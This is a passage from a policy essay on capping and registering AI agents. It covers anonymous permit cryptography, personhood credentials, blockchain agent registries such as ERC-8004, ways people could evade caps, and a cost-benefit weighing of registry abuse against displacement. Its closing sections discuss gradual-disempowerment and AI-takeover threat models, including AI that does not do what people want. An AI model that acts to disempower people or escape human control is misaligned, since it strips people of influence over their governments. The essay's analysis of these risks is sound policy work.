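This limits how often the translator can use permits, which isn't quite the same as limiting how many agents she can run. An agent that compares prices on 30 websites would need 30 permits if each website required one.

The registrar could solve this by giving each running agent a signed pass every hour in exchange for one permit. The pass would be valid until the hour ends, and shops would check its signature themselves. The translator can get only five passes for any hour, so she can't have more than five agents with valid passes at once.

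The registrar gets the national total by counting serials. If it receives 6.2 million different serials between 9:00 and 10:00, 6.2 million permits are in use. It could refuse further renewals once the count reached ten million. It can delete the serials when the hour ends, because they will never be valid again. Even if it kept them, they wouldn't show when any particular person used agents. Shops wouldn't have to contact the registrar, so there would be no lookup log either.

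Some information still leaks out:

- The registrar can see the internet address that a renewal comes from, unless the agent connects through a relay.
- A pharmacy and a union that see the same pass can match those visits, though only within the hour. Separate passes for each shop would prevent this, but the translator could then hand them out to more than five agents.
- Unequal allowances narrow down who a holder might be. Whoever checks a permit has to know the limit that applies, so if only 40 firms may run a thousand agents, every renewal under that limit comes from one of the 40.

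Shops could also check the hourly permits directly, without passes, but they would have to pool the serials to stop the translator from using the same five permits at every shop. Camenisch and colleagues have each checker send the serials and tags to a shared database. Unless the shops compared serials immediately, a sixth agent could finish its business before anyone noticed, and the only remedy would be a penalty afterwards.

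### One allowance per person

The mathematics can't stop the translator from signing up twice under different names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person at most one. For each website, the holder's software computes a separate pseudonym, called a nullifier, from the credential and the website's name, so the website can recognise her if she returns. The proposal mainly aimed to limit fake accounts, but a registrar could use the same kind of credential to hand out allowances.

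Adler and colleagues describe three ways of checking that someone hasn't enrolled before. An issuer can rely on an existing document, such as a passport or tax number, and record that it has been used to enrol without recording which credential the person received. If the agent registrar did this, even a sixth agent would reveal only a public key without a name, so the registrar could block the key but not fine its owner. However, if the translator loses her phone, the issuer doesn't know which credential to cancel. If credentials expire quickly, she won't have to wait long for a new one.

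Requiring official ID for permits would exclude people who don't have it. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 million such people. A website can offer them another way to get access, but under a compulsory cap they couldn't legally run any agents.

Biometrics, such as iris or fingerprint scans, would include nearly everyone. Many privacy and civil liberties groups object to them, for good reasons. The data are sensitive, and people can't replace their irises after a leak. Outsiders can't easily verify that a proprietary scanner has no backdoor, and accuracy may vary between demographic groups. Several countries have investigated Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project, and some restricted it, though authorities later lifted some restrictions.

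In a "web of trust", people who have already enrolled vouch for newcomers, so newcomers don't need documents or scans. This is fairly good at showing that someone exists, but it is a weak basis for a cap because it is poor at showing that she hasn't enrolled before. Her colleagues and her choir might each vouch for her under a different name.

In March 2026 World, formerly Worldcoin, released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can prove that it acts for a unique person without naming that person, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* reported that World later opened it to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. A website could use AgentKit to limit the number of agents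 per person, but only among people who have a World ID.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body decides who counts as a person. They accept that someone might then hold three credentials instead of one. With three credentials, a person subject to a cap of five agents could run fifteen. Issuers that all relied on the same national ID could check with one another for duplicates, but they would have to do so without sharing much about the people enrolled, some of whom may have chosen one issuer to avoid another.

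### Current systems and what they cost

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is now working on a similar tool for web traffic called anonymous rate-limited credentials, or ARC. According to the IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a user can show one credential up to a fixed number of times, and nobody can link those uses to one another or to when the user received it. Unlike the 2006 scheme, ARC doesn't expose someone who goes over the limit, and the server just refuses the request.

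Anonymous credit tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies a protocol in which a user receives credits from an issuer and later spends them anonymously with that issuer. After each purchase, the user gets a new credential with the updated balance, which the issuer can't see.

Cloudflare timed these systems using ARC and ACT credentials that each allowed up to 1,000 uses and blind signatures that each allowed one.

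| | Blind signature | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's time to issue | 2.69 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Checker's time per use | 0.04 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data the user sends per use | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |

At these speeds, the computing required is no obstacle to a national cap. If ten million agents renewed every hour with ARC, checking the renewals would take 7,400 seconds of processor time an hour, or about two processor cores. ACT would need five cores.

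ARC would need some adapting, though. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) applies the limit separately at each website, so a credential good for five uses allows five at every site. That can help a site limit its own traffic, but it wouldn't limit how many agents a person runs. Capping that number would require every agent to renew with a single registrar and the count to restart each hour.

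In the current versions of ARC and ACT, whoever checks a credential needs the same secret key that the issuer uses to create one. A shop that could check permits could therefore forge them, which is another reason to leave the checking to the registrar. Cloudflare says that versions without this drawback are possible but require more resources. The 2006 scheme avoids the problem because anyone can check its permits with the registrar's public key.

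Identity wallets could supply the allowance. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a system that uses the ID data in the EU's digital wallet to give each person a fixed number of identities per website and period. If the registrar were treated as a website and the number were five, each holder could have at most five identities there per period. Zero-knowledge proofs could also stop issuers from recognising the wallet's signatures, because holders would prove that they have a valid signature without showing it. People without a wallet or a suitable device would be left out.

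### Copies that share a permit

A permit shows that someone has used part of an allowance, but not how many programs are running. The translator could start fifty copies of an agent and have them share one permit. She could also have forty-nine copies translate documents on her own computer while one copy with a permit delivers the translations to clients. The registrar would count one agent in both cases.

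*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, explains why personhood credentials don't solve this. They work for people because each person has one body, but agents have no such limit, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

The registrar could make sharing less useful by limiting each pass to, say, 200 dealings an hour. ACT would suit this. It also makes copies that share a credential take turns, because each use has to finish before the user gets the next version of the credential.

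Copies of an agent could share one credential by taking turns, and this wouldn't slow them down much. Cloudflare's figures add up to about 4 milliseconds of computing per use. If messages between the agent and the server took another 50, the credential would be free again after 54 milliseconds, and about 185 copies could share it if each needed it once every ten seconds. A cap on the number of dealings would be a tighter limit. It would help against agents that contact many shops, but a bookkeeping agent working on stored files might need its credential only once, to send the finished accounts. Such an agent also escapes most other checks.

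### Rented and coerced permits

People who don't use all their permits could rent them out. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

A permit would cost more, but perhaps not enough to deter a company. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design puts a price on renting identities but doesn't prevent it, and cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for a median of $25. If renting a permit for a month cost about that much, a firm could rent a thousand for $25,000, probably less than it would pay ten bookkeepers for the month in many countries.

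The 2006 scheme slightly discourages lending, because the lender is exposed if the borrower uses a sixth permit or if they both use the same permit number in the same hour. But as Damgård and colleagues recognised, a system can detect this kind of copying only if both people connect, so a lender who keeps her own agents switched off runs no risk from an honest borrower.

Renting undermines a total cap less than a cap per holder. If five million people have two permits each, only ten million permits can be in use, whoever controls them. The firm with a thousand rented permits still defeats the aim of spreading agents widely, but it has to pay the residents it rents from. A legislature worried about displacement might welcome those payments, since some of the money would reach people who had lost work.

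Coercion has no such benefit. An employer could make handing over permits a condition of a job, or a violent husband could take his wife's. The law can forbid both, but anonymity makes enforcement harder because inspectors at the registrar couldn't see that one firm was using a thousand people's permits. They would have to find out from the firm's records or from someone willing to complain.

### Tying permits to a device

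A registrar could require people to keep the permit's secrets in a secure chip in their phone, from which they can't be copied. Someone who wanted to lend a permit would then have to lend her phone, and a thief couldn't copy thousands of permits remotely.

However, the chip can't check who benefits from its answers. Many agents run in data centres, so the translator's phone would have to renew permits for software running elsewhere, and it could do the same for a stranger who paid her. A face scan at each renewal would make this harder, but with five agents running all day, she would have to scan her face up to 120 times.

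A country that tied permits to approved phones would also let a few companies decide which devices can run a legal agent. Mozilla's *Pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) criticises systems that use built-in chips to prove to a website that a visitor's device runs approved software. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have let websites decide which browsers to accept. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, hide a person's visits from websites much better, but they require a device that Apple controls. They also depend on the party that vouches for the device not working with the party that issues the tokens to track the user. Mozilla has an interest here because such systems could shut out its browser, but its objection is sound.

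Mozilla's alternative relies on anything that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account. The organisation that provides it would vouch for the user, and a website would learn only that someone it trusts had done so. An agent could use its owner's credentials or have its operator vouch for it. This is a sensible way to stop one person from flooding a website, since it hardly matters for that purpose if she gets twice her share. It wouldn't work for a strict cap, because a person with four subscriptions and two phone numbers could collect six allowances.

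### Harm within the limit

If one of the translator's five agents cheats a pensioner out of his savings, nobody can use its permit to trace it to her. She hasn't repeated a serial, so the second tag needed to recover her key doesn't exist. The pensioner would have to rely on other evidence, such as the account that received the money.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose using such credentials to let websites limit automated visitors without tying requests to a sender. An earlier draft, IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), acknowledges that anonymity rules out any control that depends on knowing the abuser's identity, including lists of banned agents and audits of what a particular agent has done.

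Personhood credentials help somewhat more. A marketplace that catches a dishonest agent can ban the credential behind it, so the owner can't open another account there. But Adler and colleagues concede that a victim can sue only someone who can be identified, and that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify the owner.

A legislature could add escrowed tracing to anonymous permits, giving a trustee the power to identify holders. Camenisch and colleagues say their scheme could support this with a few more calculations per use. The translator's anonymity would then depend on the trustee as well as the mathematics. A more modest arrangement would require a traceable identity only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent handles someone else's savings, and allow an anonymous permit for ordering a book.

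### Refusing and withdrawing permits

Anonymous permits also stop an official from singling out the newsletter agent of the publisher who wrote about the road contract, because nothing connects the agent's pass to her. But he may still be able to cut off all her agents using only her name. Camenisch and colleagues describe an optional feature in which the registrar keeps a number for each person at enrolment. The registrar can later cancel one person's permits, without affecting anyone else's, by publishing an update based on that number.

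Without this feature, her permits would last for life and the official couldn't revoke them after she had enrolled, but a court couldn't revoke a convicted fraudster's permits either. Credentials that expire every year would be a compromise, but they would give the official a chance to refuse her at each renewal. Even if renewal were automatic, she would still depend on the registrar to sign each new credential.

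## Registries without a central operator

Even with anonymous permits, the newsletter publisher needs one registrar to sign her next credential. Some AI agent registries have no single registrar, because several organisations share the work or software does it. Another approach keeps the registrar but makes all its changes public.

In a federation, several registries accept one another's entries. The publisher could register her agents with a university or a trade association, and shops would accept them as if a ministry had registered them. If one registry treated her badly, she could move to another. But if one member sells entries to anyone, every shop has to accept them until the other members expel the seller. Whoever decides on expulsions has some of the power a central registrar would have.

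A blockchain is a list of records that many independent computers store and update under shared rules. A registry can be a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. Anyone who pays a small network fee can then add an entry without approval.

A public append-only log lets outsiders see whatever the registrar does. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. Google engineers developed it after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in 2011 and made a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Issuers enter their certificates in public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack proof of logging. Google can now search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

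The log's operator computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one is left. Changing an old entry would change that final fingerprint, so outsiders who have saved it could detect the change. In a log of ten million entries, 24 fingerprints are enough to prove that the log contains a particular entry. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders also have to compare the final fingerprints they receive with one another.

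An agent registrar could record every permit it issued or revoked in a public log, identifying each holder by number instead of name. If shops accepted only logged permits, the registrar couldn't secretly issue an extra 100,000 to the interior ministry, because the public total would rise. A publisher who lost her permits the day after running a story about a road could also use the log to prove when the registrar revoked them. But the log would only expose these abuses, so it wouldn't stop a registrar that was willing to commit them openly.

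### Who controls existing registries

Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five designs, which divide control quite differently:

| Design | Who keeps the records | How an agent or tool gets in |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry, for tools that agents use | One central service, which others can copy | The publisher logs in with a GitHub account and may have to prove control of a web domain |
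| A2A Agent Cards | Each agent's owner, on the owner's website | The owner posts a file |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft, for each customer organisation | Agents made with certain Microsoft tools appear automatically |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory | Many connected directories | A publisher adds a signed record, though directories may choose which others to connect to |
| NANDA Index | A federation, with copies planned at 15 universities | A registry signs a short record that links to details kept elsewhere |

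These designs mainly help people find and verify agents. Entra comes closest to a full count, but it covers only the agents that one organisation makes with Microsoft's tools. An A2A agent whose owner posts no file doesn't appear anywhere.

Singh and colleagues favour federation because a central registry can fail all at once or lock its users in. Several of them work at MIT and Cisco and are building NANDA and AGNTCY, so they have a stake in that conclusion. They model neutral governance on ICANN, which oversees internet domain names. ICANN is independent of any one company but is still a central body.

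Blockchain registration, which the survey mentioned only as a possible addition to AGNTCY, has grown quickly since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. Much of this growth comes from the ERC-8004 standard.

### How ERC-8004 works

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard that defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The first draft came out in August 2025, and the standard has changed considerably since. It went live on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, on 29 January 2026 and now runs on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from Alchemy, which sells access to blockchains.

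Suppose the translator wants her agent to take paid work from other agents. She sends a request from her cryptocurrency wallet, and the identity registry gives the agent the next free number. The blockchain records that number, her wallet's address and a link to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The entry is a token, which she can sell along with any reputation the agent has earned.

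A law firm's agent then hires hers to translate a contract, and the firm leaves a score in the reputation registry. The blockchain stores the firm's wallet address, the score and up to two labels, such as "quality". The firm can link to a longer review with proof of payment. If the firm withdraws the score, the registry marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. Owners may not rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet.

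The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and would lose money if their report were false. It isn't part of the official deployment, because its developers withdrew it for rework.

### Entries, activity and duplicates

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 entries made on three networks by 13 May 2026.

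| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Entries held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Only about 12,000 entries, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. Many entries also look like copies. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different descriptions among the 98,702 agents with usable ones, and the 50 most common descriptions covered 77% of these agents.

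Registration was especially concentrated at the start. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that the first 10,000 entries took 7.7 hours to register and belonged to 394 wallets, ten of which held just over half. Some large holders only passed entries on. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

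The figures for reviewers are less certain because Xiong and colleagues flagged wallets whose first money came from the same source, a test that could also catch strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. But fake reviews are cheap, since the median fee for a review was between a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the network. At least 98.7% of reviews on each network included no evidence of a payment or task.

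Even public entries are hard to count. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 on 26 networks on 3 August. Their figures for Ethereum and Base were about 10% and 20% lower than Xiong and colleagues' figures for May, although the registry had been open for nearly three more months. The difference may be because Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain records directly, while Jin and colleagues used totals from a public interface. A government that wanted to enforce a cap would have to decide which count was official.

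### Limiting numbers without a registrar

A smart contract could enforce a total cap quite well. ERC-8004 already numbers entries in order, so a similar program with a cap of 10 million could reject any further entry, whoever applied. If nobody could change the program, no official could make an exception for political allies.

Each network numbers its own entries. A cap on Ethereum entries wouldn't affect Base, so the law would have to recognise one network or combine the counts. Abandoned agents would also keep their places unless entries expired. And because anyone can register many agents at once, a speculator could take thousands of places and resell them, much like an auction except that the speculator would get the money.

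A cap per holder is harder to enforce. The program can limit each wallet to three agents, but one person can open a thousand wallets. Somebody has to vouch that each applicant is a different person, perhaps by issuing personhood credentials, and can then refuse an applicant just as a registrar could. Blycha and colleagues take the opposite approach and tie every agent to an identified legal person. This also needs someone in charge, and they list the registry's governance as an open question.

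*AgentValve* tries to make false identities harmless instead of preventing them. Each agent limits how much money it trusts other agents with, and a payment to a stranger has to follow a chain of these limits. If honest agents trust a fraudster's identities with $20 in total, they can have no more than $20 at risk with him at any time, however many identities he has. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. However, the network has to start with some agents that everyone trusts, and somebody has to choose them. The method also doesn't limit the number of agents, so it wouldn't help a bookkeeper who loses her clients to 10,000 honest ones.

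### Public and permanent records

A public registry could solve one of the worst problems with a central registry, the operator's log of who looked up which agent. For example, a pharmacy with its own copy of the records can check an agent's entry without telling anyone.

But everyone can see what the registry records. The law firm's competitors can see its review of the translator's agent and infer that the firm probably used her services. If agents also pay through the blockchain, they leave a more complete trail. Jin and colleagues studied x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services in digital dollars called USDC. They used public records on the Base blockchain to identify 11.6 million payments, averaging 5.5 cents, by 16,892 buyers in 30 days.

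If the warehouse worker's agents paid the union and the employment law firm this way, her employer could see the payments without hacking a database or getting a court order. He would need to know which wallet was hers, but he might if he had once refunded her travel costs through it. Using separate wallets would help only a little, because Xiong and colleagues' method for exposing fake reviewers, which traces where wallets got their first money, could also link one honest person's wallets.

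A public register exposes a person to everyone, whereas a closed state register would expose her only to officials and anyone who obtained their data.

A participant in the forum thread *ERC-8004* proposed a new transaction type that would permanently identify the wallet address of whoever authorised the agent's transaction. This would make fraud easier to trace, but it would also leave a public record of each honest transaction.

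Registry records on a blockchain are hard to reconcile with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which often lets people have their personal data erased. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* presents the permanence of links on the blockchain as a safeguard for audits. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the law requires someone to keep, so a government might justify a compulsory register more easily than a company could justify a voluntary one.

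A registry can reduce the conflict by keeping personal details elsewhere and putting only a fingerprint of them on the blockchain. The fingerprint has to be computed from the details and a long random number, because otherwise anyone could compute fingerprints for a list of names and look for a match. If the operator later deletes the details and the random number, what remains on the blockchain is practically meaningless.

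Many ERC-8004 users write the whole description into the link itself, which puts it on the blockchain. This is true of 81% of entries on BNB Smart Chain and about 29% on Ethereum and Base. Together, these entries make up more than half of all those that Xiong and colleagues studied. Liu removed email addresses from the service records in his published dataset, but he could not remove them from the original records.

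### Gateways, wallets and payment firms

Few pharmacies would keep their own copy of a blockchain. Most would probably look up agents through a gateway company such as Alchemy, whose guide shows developers how to fetch an agent's entry with an Alchemy key. The gateway could then log the lookups, as a registrar would. A pharmacy can change gateways, but its customers won't know which one it uses.

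Gateways can also refuse requests. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The contracts kept running, but Alchemy and another gateway, Infura, blocked access through their services. Circle, which issues USDC, froze coins at the sanctioned addresses. People with technical skills could still reach the contracts directly, but most users of an agent registry wouldn't know how.

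Payments also go through a small number of companies or services. Jin and colleagues found 21 that process x402 payments, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* shows that Coinbase's service requires a key from Coinbase. An official who wanted to cut off the publisher's agents could start with these 21.

The registry software may also have an owner. In *ERC-8004 in production*, a developer objects that a single registry gives its owner control over agent identity on an entire network. Another participant notes that the contract is upgradable, so somebody can change its rules. The developer runs a rival system with a separate registry for each collection of tokens, but the objection is sound, because a court or a government can pressure whoever holds that power.

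Some blockchain projects let token holders vote on the rules, usually in proportion to their holdings. ERC-8004 has no such token. If a capped registry used this method, a bank that wanted more permits could buy tokens to get more votes.

### The advocates' replies

Advocates value these registries mainly because nobody can quietly remove an agent. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account said the standard would let AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers". If nobody could change the contract, an official couldn't delete the publisher's entry. The official would instead have to get shops, gateways and payment firms to ignore it, much as officials had to press many banks in Operation Choke Point.

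A registry that can't turn anyone away protects fraudsters as well as the publisher, just as permits that nobody can revoke do. It also fits poorly with a cap on agents per holder, since it can't refuse a fourth agent. If the law made shops check a separate list of approved holders, whoever kept that list would be the new registrar.

Singh, of Alchemy, concedes that fake reviews are cheap and that people can buy old identities with clean histories, but says the standard is meant to put information about agents in a shared public format, where no single company controls it. That is a fair defence of a directory, but it doesn't answer the objections to using one to enforce a cap.

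Advocates also argue that people can leave a registrar they dislike. This works well for an A2A card, which its owner can move to another web host. But an ERC-8004 agent that moves from Base to another network starts there without its reputation. One forum participant described a similar problem with custodians, companies that hold cryptocurrency for others. If the custodian signs an agent's payments and reviews, the agent's financial history stays under the custodian's key when the owner moves to a competitor.

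An owner could leave Werbach's voluntary registry altogether, but under a compulsory cap the publisher could move only to another legally recognised registrar, and only if it had permits left.

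## Weighing abuse of the registry against displacement by uncounted agents

Divided registers, anonymous permits and blockchains can make a capped registry less dangerous, but not safe. Whether the remaining danger is worth accepting depends on how much harm uncounted agents could do. If they only took clients from some bookkeepers, a government could pay for retraining, and few people would want a national registry. The more serious argument for a cap is that displacement could also deprive people of their influence over the government.

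### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also depend on people. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to fight. According to the paper, this dependence gave states a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights.

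AI could weaken a government's dependence on its people even if no AI system tried to seize power. Suppose agents take over most of a country's bookkeeping, and then most of its other office work. Firms that replace people undercut those that don't, so the rest follow or close. The treasury collects less from wages and more from AI companies' profits. A strike by the remaining bookkeepers causes little disruption. Agents also handle benefit claims and help the police predict protests, so there are fewer officials who could refuse an order. People can still vote, but the government loses little by ignoring them.

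Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal. They expect losses in one area to speed up losses in others, because companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it. In the milder version of their scenario, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic goods.

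*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the companies and computers, so income from AI would go to those owners and governments could tax it. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners, executives and officials would gain enormous power. The notes rate that outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want, as about ten times more likely than well-behaved AI leaving every human powerless.

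The bookkeepers would lose influence in either case, so displacement would still be harmful even if this objection is right. But the objection affects which agents a cap should cover. If the danger comes from a few large firms and ministries, limiting their agents matters far more than counting everyone's holiday-planning agents.

Another reply is that politics can deal with the problem. *How to Count AIs* suggests taxing AI and paying people who lose their jobs, and notes that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues object that a state which pays everyone's income gains economic leverage over them. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on payments alone, but it is not decisive. Pensioners in many countries already live on state payments that politicians are afraid to cut, although those countries still need most of their other adults to work and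 pay taxes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People would notice the decline, organise and resist, which might slow or reverse it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise expects people to respond better once they can see the problem, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* describes leaving the problem to future AI as one way researchers avoid the argument. Resistance makes the worst outcome less likely, but it works best while the government still needs the people resisting.

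### Agents and jobs in 2026

Nobody has counted the world's AI agents. The research firm IDC estimated that 28.6 million were active in 2025 and forecast 79.4 million for 2026 and 2.2 billion for 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) instead uses projected memory chip shipments to estimate how many agents the available hardware could run. It estimates that computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Some of that hardware may be deployed late or used for other purposes.

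Internet traffic is a poor measure of how many AI agents are in use. Fortune (2026) reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, but programs that collect text to train AI models still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, similarly found that 52% of requests from web crawlers at Cloudflare were for AI training. Traffic also varies by task, and one agent that compares prices can send more requests than a hundred that write letters.

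AI's effects on work have been modest so far. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025, although the number of jobs also fell by 6,000. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace more people after 2027. One of the bank's economists estimated that up to 9% of workers could be displaced during the transition, with losses speeding up in downturns.

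Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of Americans and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI, so they call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

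*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) studied 41 countries and found a less worrying pattern. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at foreign affiliates of firms that adopted AI, but mainly because those affiliates added senior staff. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The study's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of that gap.

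These studies cover AI in general, so they don't show how many jobs a cap on agents would save. An accountant who does two people's work with an ordinary chatbot displaces someone without using an agent. The studies also don't measure political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Their paper includes a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion, so a healthy job market neither refutes nor supports their concern.

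People disagree about whether caps would be a good response even to severe displacement. Irwin and Brown reported that Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three US presidents, would instead use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula helps to show what supporters and opponents of a full registry disagree about. On this margin, the registry does more good than harm if

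*p* × *e* × *D* > *q* × *A*

Here *p* is the chance of serious displacement, *D* is the loss it would cause, and *e* is the share of it that the registry prevents. The registry also adds a chance *q* of serious abuse, which would cause a loss *A*.

If *p* is 10%, *e* is 0.2, and the two losses are equally bad, the registry breaks even when it adds two percentage points to the chance of serious abuse. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them, but changing one at a time shows how much the break-even point depends on each.

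| Change from the example | Break-even value of *q* |
|---|---|
| No change | 2% |
| The registry prevents half as much displacement (*e* = 0.1) | 1% |
| Serious displacement is a tenth as likely (*p* = 1%) | 0.2% |
| Abuse is half as bad as displacement | 4% |
| The cap also costs people cheap services worth 1% of *D* | 1% |

Even 0.2 may be too optimistic for *e*. That value would be right if permit checks reached half of the work that displaces people and the cap prevented 40% of that half. If customers then sent half of the prevented work to agents abroad, *e* would fall to 0.1. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps", because companies have more reason to get round a limit the more value it sacrifices. They also warn that countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't.

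Anonymous permits would make abuse less likely and less harmful, so even a leaky cap could pass the test. But past abuses of registers don't show whether *q* is 1% or 3%, and the result of the example depends on which is right. The formula is therefore useful for spotting bad arguments, such as those that assume a perfect cap, but it can't settle the question.

### How displacement makes abuse more likely

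The formula also wrongly treats the two risks as independent. A government that needs its citizens' work, taxes and cooperation has reasons not to use a registry against them. Displacement weakens those reasons, so the registry becomes most dangerous where the cap has failed to prevent it.

Suppose the registry adds 1 percentage point to the chance of abuse if people keep their influence, but 20 points if they lose it. The cap cuts the chance that they lose it from 10% to 8%. The registry then adds 0.92 × 1 plus 0.08 × 20, or about 2.5 points, which is above the break-even of 2 points. Someone who looked only at today's government would have estimated 1 point and approved the registry.

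But a government that no longer needed its people might have many other ways of watching them, such as phones, cameras and bank records, in which case the registry would add less to the danger. If it added 10 points instead of 20, the total would be 1.7 and the registry would pass again. To the extent that the cap works, it also preserves the influence that restrains the government.

A cap can also create a new dependence. A bookkeeper who keeps her clients only because the government limits agents has a reason not to annoy the ministry that renews the limit. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same leverage from state payments, and a cap would create it even if the registry contained no names.

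*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that legislators should tax AI use before states come to depend on AI revenue and lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to safeguards on a registry. If a parliament waits until people have lost influence, the government may no longer have to accept limits on who can read the records.

### Surveillance as protection

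In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in their kitchen, for example, preventing disaster might require watching nearly everyone. Bostrom imagines people wearing devices with cameras and microphones that computers and officials monitor. He also warns that building such a system creates the risk that a tyrant could use it, even if the builders never intend this.

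Displacement resembles one of Bostrom's categories, in which many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons and together ruin everyone. A shopkeeper who switches to a bookkeeping agent does no more harm than someone who drives to work, but millions of such decisions could change who holds power.

Displacement is a much weaker reason for total surveillance than a bomb someone could build in a kitchen. One person who evades surveillance could destroy a city with such a bomb, but a thousand unregistered agents would make almost no difference in a country that has 30 million agents. A government worried about displacement can therefore tolerate missing a great many agents, and it gains little by monitoring people who have only one or two.

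Both dangers could also be hard to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of people who survive as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't prove either condition, since people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules. Voters who can still tax AI companies or break them up have not been permanently disempowered.

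Parliament can repeal a registry law and order the records deleted, but it can't be sure that no agency kept a copy. Repeal also takes a campaign, and the registrar can hinder campaigners who need permits for the agents that write their letters and raise money. Anonymous permits that officials can't revoke would make repeal easier, as would a law that lapses unless parliament renews it.

### Different countries and different people

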